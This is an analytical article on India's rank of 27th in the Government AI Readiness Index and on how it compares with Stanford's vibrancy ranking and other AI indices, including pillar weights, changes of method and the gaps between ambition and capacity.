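Neither party had much to gain from noticing how narrow Amodei's remark was. He was describing a few minutes on a stage, and in the passage that caused the row he did not mention the closed halls, the missing buses or the queues. He also had a motive for blaming the arrangements, because he was being asked why he had not taken Altman's hand. In the same interview he said he had left OpenAI over a lack of trust. Altman's account supports him on the confusion, but the other executives received the same sudden instruction and followed it. Yadav's description of two security teams giving opposite orders is much better evidence of how the organisers ran the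 summit, and it was public four months before the parties began arguing about the clip.

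## India's rank of 27th for AI readiness

Amodei's remark in June renewed talk of whether India is ready for the role it wants in AI. Telecom Live's *India’s AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness*, an extract the trade site reposted after the summit, used two global indices as a "sobering reality check" on India's ambition to shape the AI revolution. One was the Government AI Readiness Index 2025, which ranks India 27th. A readiness index combines many indicators into one score for how prepared a country or government is for AI.

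### An index from before the summit

Both indices came out before the summit, so they don't assess it, though the commentary's statement that they appeared "within weeks of the summit" could suggest otherwise. Oxford Insights, the consultancy that compiles the readiness index, first published it in December 2025, and Cruz (2025) reported the results on 24 December in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*. Oxford Insights released a corrected version in January 2026 because the first contained wrong scores and ranks.

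In the corrected version, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) describe the summit as a future event that could open "new global pathways" for AI development. India's rank of 27th therefore did not depend on the summit and is not an assessment of it.

The Indian government cited the rank before the critics did. In a table dated 12 February, four days before the summit opened, the Press Information Bureau's *AI@Work* (2026) listed it as good news. The table also included India's third place in a Stanford University ranking and its score of 49.3 on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) index, on which other emerging and developing economies averaged 42.1.

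India's rank of 27th is strong for a country with its income. Of the 26 countries ahead of it, only China and Brazil are not high-income countries, and the next-best country in South and Central Asia, Türkiye, came 53rd. But the rank falls well short of Modi's goal. He said during the summit that India should be among the top three AI superpowers, "not just in consumption, but in creation", according to The Week's *India needs more than a summit to open the doors to AI* (2026).

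Some critics also wrote about "readiness" when their complaint was about the summit itself. Nagaland Post's *AI ambition without economic prudence is a risk* concluded, "The gap between rhetoric and readiness has rarely looked wider," but based this on the mismanagement and no-shows at the summit. Problems such as long queues are poor evidence of how well a country can build or use AI.

### How India's score adds up

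Oxford Insights assesses how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. It scores 195 governments on 69 indicators, which it groups into 14 dimensions and then into six pillars. Each pillar has a score from 0 to 100.

Iida and colleagues do not state the weight of each pillar. The weights in the table below are very probably the real ones, because they reproduce the published totals for India, Britain, France and Brazil to two decimal places. India's place on each pillar comes from ranking the published pillar scores.

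| Pillar | What it covers | India's score | India's place | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | A national plan for AI, resources for it and international cooperation | 96.00 | Joint 5th | 10% | 9.60 |
| AI infrastructure | Computing power, supporting technology and data | 63.31 | 21st | 25% | 15.83 |
| Governance | Principles and rules that protect rights and the public interest | 64.03 | 76th | 15% | 9.60 |
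| Public sector adoption | Trials and use of AI in government, and online public services | 79.07 | 31st | 15% | 11.86 |
| Development and diffusion | The AI industry, skills and the spread of AI through the economy | 54.85 | 25th | 25% | 13.71 |
| Resilience | Preparation for social, economic, environmental and security risks | 59.46 | 40th | 10% | 5.95 |
| Total | | | 27th | 100% | 66.55 |

Among the index's pillars, India ranks joint fifth for its plans but 76th for governance, behind Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. This is the best support in the index for a gap between ambition and readiness. The overall rank hides the gap because a high score on one pillar offsets a low score on another.

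The commentary attributed India's rank to "middling performance on governance, regulatory quality, and public-sector capability". It was right about governance but mostly wrong about the public sector, because public-sector adoption is India's second-highest score and is well above Britain's (68.93) and Japan's (72.71).

The pillar on development and diffusion is the closest match to Modi's goal of India being a leading creator of AI, and it is India's weakest. India scored 54.85, compared with 88.16 for the United States, 74.67 for China and 69.03 for Canada, which came third. That leaves India about 14 points short of the top three. This score would therefore be better evidence against Modi's claim than India's overall rank.

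Even a large improvement in India's governance score, from 64 to 80, would raise its total by only 2.4 points and move it to 25th, ahead of Switzerland and Italy. A government concerned mainly with its rank would have little reason to make that effort, although better protection against faulty public systems could matter a great deal to the people who depend on those systems.

### Why the climb from 46th is not all progress

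India ranked 46th of 188 countries in the 2024 edition, according to Deccan Herald's *In the global AI race, can India run fast enough*. It rose 19 places to 27th in a year. Iida and colleagues attribute "India's strong year-on-year progress" to a flurry of measures in 2025, and the Press Information Bureau repeated the explanation almost word for word.

India did make progress. It published guidelines on AI governance, and the 38,000 chips in its subsidy scheme far exceed the original target of 10,000. But Oxford Insights also changed the test between the two editions:

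| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How ready is a government to use AI in public services? | To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public? |
| Indicators | 40 | 69 |
| Pillars | Three: government, technology sector, data and infrastructure | Six |
| Weighting | Every pillar counted equally | Some pillars count two and a half times as much as others |
| Countries | 188 | 195 |
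| India | 46th | 27th |
| China | 23rd | 8th |

The details of the earlier method come from UCLA's *Data Critique*, an analysis of the 2024 data. The broader question alone could change countries' ranks, because governments now get credit for promoting AI in schools and industry, which a test of public services would not have counted.

China's rise from 23rd in 2024 to eighth in the next edition shows why ranks from the two editions are hard to compare. China was already one of the two leading AI powers in 2024, so its readiness is unlikely to have improved that much in a year. Iida and colleagues say that the rise reflects growing evidence of China's capabilities, and that even eighth place probably understates them because outsiders have little access to information about the government's use of AI. Spain rose from 31st to 13th between the same editions. Such large jumps by several countries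 at once are probably due in part to the new method.

India scores slightly below Switzerland, the host of the 2027 summit, but their order depends on how the index weights its six pillars. With the 2025 weights, Switzerland scores 66.95 and India 66.55. If all six pillars counted equally, India would score 69.45 and Switzerland 65.39, and India would rise one place to 26th. Switzerland has better infrastructure and a stronger AI sector, but it scores only 39 for policy capacity. India excels in policy, which counts for more under equal weights.

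Correcting errors was enough to change countries' ranks. Between the December ranking reported by Cruz and the January version, China fell from sixth to eighth, South Korea rose from eighth to fifth, Taiwan fell from 26th to 31st, and the Philippines rose from 49th to 43rd. The corrections therefore raised the Philippines six places within weeks, almost as many as the seven its press had just celebrated as a year's progress.

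Applying the 2025 method to 2024 data would give a fair measure of India's progress. If that placed India 35th in 2024, for example, about eight of the 19 places it climbed would come from improvement relative to other countries, and the other 11 from the change of method. Without this comparison, there is no way to tell how much of the climb came from each.

### Why Stanford puts India third

The second index in the commentary is the Global AI Vibrancy Tool from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It measures the size and activity of a country's AI sector more than its government's preparedness. According to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, it uses 42 indicators on subjects including research, economic strength, infrastructure, policy and public opinion.

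This index also came out before the summit. According to The Wire's *India's AI vibrancy is real, so is the power and water crunch*, Vaishnaw cited it at the World Economic Forum in Davos after the head of the IMF had described India as a second-level AI power. India did rank third, as the minister said, but its score of 21.59 was well below China's 36.95 and only a little over a quarter of the United States' 78.60.

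Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026) notes that the tool covers only 36 countries. The two indices conflict less than their headline ranks suggest, because India's rank of 27th out of 195 puts it in the top seventh of the Oxford table.

Population size explains part of the difference. Many measures of AI activity are national totals, such as the number of research papers or software projects, and a country with more than 1.4 billion people will usually produce more of both than a smaller one. India accounted for 19.9% of the AI projects on GitHub in 2024, according to the Press Information Bureau. India has over 200 times as many people as Singapore, so it would have more than twice as many projects even if the average Singaporean started 100 times as many as the average Indian.

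A big pool of programmers can be useful because it attracts employers and customers, but its size does not show how well an average Indian university, hospital or ministry can use AI. Oxford Insights, which assesses governments, ranks Singapore 7th and India 27th.

Some of India's high scores are based on rates rather than the size of its population. The Free Press Journal's *India tops global index in AI skills penetration, hiring* (2026) reported that India beat the United States on talent because of how widely its workers have AI skills and how fast its employers hire for them. India's AI skills penetration is 2.5 times the global average for the same set of occupations. However, a high hiring rate can also mean that companies are short of specialists and competing for them.

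The Week accepted the figures but questioned what they meant. It noted that ChatGPT has more than 100 million users in India, the most of any country outside the United States, and that an Ernst & Young report gave India an AI adoption score of 53 against a global average of 34. It concluded that Indians use a great deal of AI but create nothing at the cutting edge. A single score that combines use with original research can make a country that is strong only in use look strong in both.

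### Other rankings and what they agree on

A third ranking is less favorable to India. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece in the telecoms trade press, places India 18th of 24 economies, between Saudi Arabia and Brazil, with a score of 72.8. It also places the United States tenth, behind Sweden and Finland, which is hard to reconcile with the American lead in frontier AI. The index is therefore better evidence of how widely rankings differ than of India's standing.

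UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, launched an assessment of India's AI readiness at the summit. The assessment does not rank India, which makes it harder to quote in a headline, but a ministry deciding what to fix needs to know India's weaknesses more than its rank.

*The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes nine AI indexes and similar tools as of September 2025. *Are We Ready for AI?*, a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, compared seven leading rankings of AI readiness and governance and found that they did not agree closely, with average correlations of only 33–47%. Identical rankings would have a correlation of 100%, and unrelated ones would have a correlation of about zero.

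Some disagreement between rankings is reasonable, since a ranking of safeguards and a ranking of research should have different leaders. But politicians and journalists cause confusion when they treat any of them as a measure of "AI readiness" in general, because a minister can then accurately cite third place while a critic accurately cites 27th.

### Whether readiness rankings mislead governments

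The Inter-American Development Bank's note warns that rankings may encourage countries to "invest for the index". The Oxford index could do this because a national AI strategy helps a country's score on the policy capacity pillar, and officials can write a strategy much faster than they can train engineers or improve the electricity supply. Egypt and Serbia both score 100 on that pillar, ahead of the United States on 92.5, yet they finish 52nd and 40th overall. To the index's credit, the pillar's low weight limits the reward for writing documents.

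The Pioneer's *Why AI readiness rankings are misleading India*, a column by a physicist at the University of North Carolina, argues that rankings treat more models, pilots, data and computing power as progress, when these may only increase a country's exposure to mistakes. On this view, a state is ready if it can pause an automated system in a crisis, let local officials overrule it, reverse wrong decisions quickly and name the person responsible. According to the column, India has plenty of AI capability but lacks "institutional braking power".

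The column's main evidence is a 2022 report by India's national auditor, which documented that people entitled to welfare were widely refused it because identity checks failed or records did not match. Frontline officials could not overrule the system on the spot. The column acknowledges that many of these failures came before AI. They are still relevant because the same offices would have to correct an AI system's mistakes.

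If an automated system makes 100 million welfare decisions a year and gets 1% wrong, it makes a million errors. Officials who can review 2,000 appeals on each of 250 working days would get through only 500,000, so the backlog would grow every year. Buying more chips would raise the country's infrastructure score but wouldn't help the people waiting for a review.

The criticism fits Stanford's tool better than Oxford's. Iida and colleagues do score governance and resilience, and India's 76th place for governance is consistent with the column's argument. But a country can have good written principles and still be slow to restore a family's food ration. The column also undervalues computing power and skills. A government without them can't build its own systems or examine those it buys, so it would have less control over AI.

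### Better evidence of the gap

Ambition and readiness are both too broad to compare directly, so it is better to look for evidence on whether India is meeting each aim.

The most relevant evidence on computing power is *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 report by the research firm Rhodium Group. It found that India is building computing capacity for AI faster than it can use it, and that domestic capacity is severely underused despite subsidised prices. This gap between capacity and use is real, but it differs from the one most critics describe. It also undermines Ambani's claim at the summit that scarce and expensive computing power is the main constraint on AI. Building everything in the summit's investment pledges would not by itself close the gap.

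A survey by The Dialogue, an Indian policy think tank, helps to explain the empty capacity. It covered 308 people and organisations with a stake in AI and found that the main constraints were a shortage of skilled workers and a lack of standardised data, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026). The skills shortage can be consistent with Stanford's high score for Indian talent, since India may have very many people with some AI skills but too few who can build advanced systems. The survey identifies a problem that a national total hides, but it can't show how large the shortage is because it only records opinions.

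The government's spending does not match these constraints well. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, cites an analysis that found that computing subsidies take more than 40% of the IndiaAI programme's five-year budget of about 104 billion rupees. Sahdev argues that computing power gets cheaper every year without public money, whereas nobody but the government will collect good data in India's many languages. This is a persuasive argument for changing the balance of spending, particularly if chips are standing idle, but a weaker one against any subsidy, because a start-up that needs to train a model now cannot wait for prices to fall.

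The Oxford report probably overstates India's federal spending on AI infrastructure. Iida and colleagues describe almost $1.3 billion of federal investment over five years as money for AI infrastructure, but that is roughly the budget of the whole IndiaAI programme, which also pays for skills, data and other work. If it is the same money, spending on infrastructure is about half what the report states.

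India has unveiled a series of foundation models called Chariot-1, the first of several efforts under the IndiaAI programme to create sovereign models, according to *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?* (Lan, 2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The release shows that Indian developers can build such systems. Independent tests of Indian and foreign models on the same tasks would show whether the Indian ones are good enough to compete.

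Sarvam, an Indian developer with preferential access to government-supported chips, has announced a service for running openly available models, including several from China. Citing this case, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that India should measure its ambitions by the depth of its AI industry, not by how many companies it supports or how many chips it allocates. Sarvam's decision may make business sense, and the service could help Indian customers, but it suggests that subsidising a company to build models does not ensure that its customers will want only those models.

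It is also debatable whether India should aim to create frontier models. Analysts told CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) that India is not yet at the frontier, so wider adoption and its consequences are more immediate concerns. By that standard, India's large number of AI users is itself an achievement, and the harder test is whether public services improve.

| Aim | Evidence that would test it | What is known |
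|---|---|---|
| To be among the top three creators of AI | Results of Indian and foreign models on the same independent tests, and how many customers choose each | India has new models of its own, but Sarvam is also offering foreign ones |
| To give more people access to computing power | How many subsidised chips are in use, by whom and after what waiting time | Rhodium Group found severe underuse |
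| To improve public services | Error rates, the number of appeals and the time officials take to reverse a wrong decision | The 2022 audit found wrongful refusals that local officials could not correct |
| To spread useful AI skills | Vacancies that employers cannot fill, by type of job | Stakeholders report shortages despite India's high score for talent |

Surveys of people who use AI at work could supplement the ranking. Public First, a research company, questioned 3,335 public sector workers in ten countries, including about 300 in India. The Indian sample has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points at best, and an online survey will miss many village offices with poor internet. Even so, a clerk can report whether an AI tool saves time or creates extra work, which an index based on strategies and chip counts cannot measure.

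The figures on computing would be the easiest to obtain, because the IndiaAI programme subsidises the chips and so should know which organisations use them and for how many hours. It could publish those numbers quarterly, with separate totals for start-ups, universities and public bodies.
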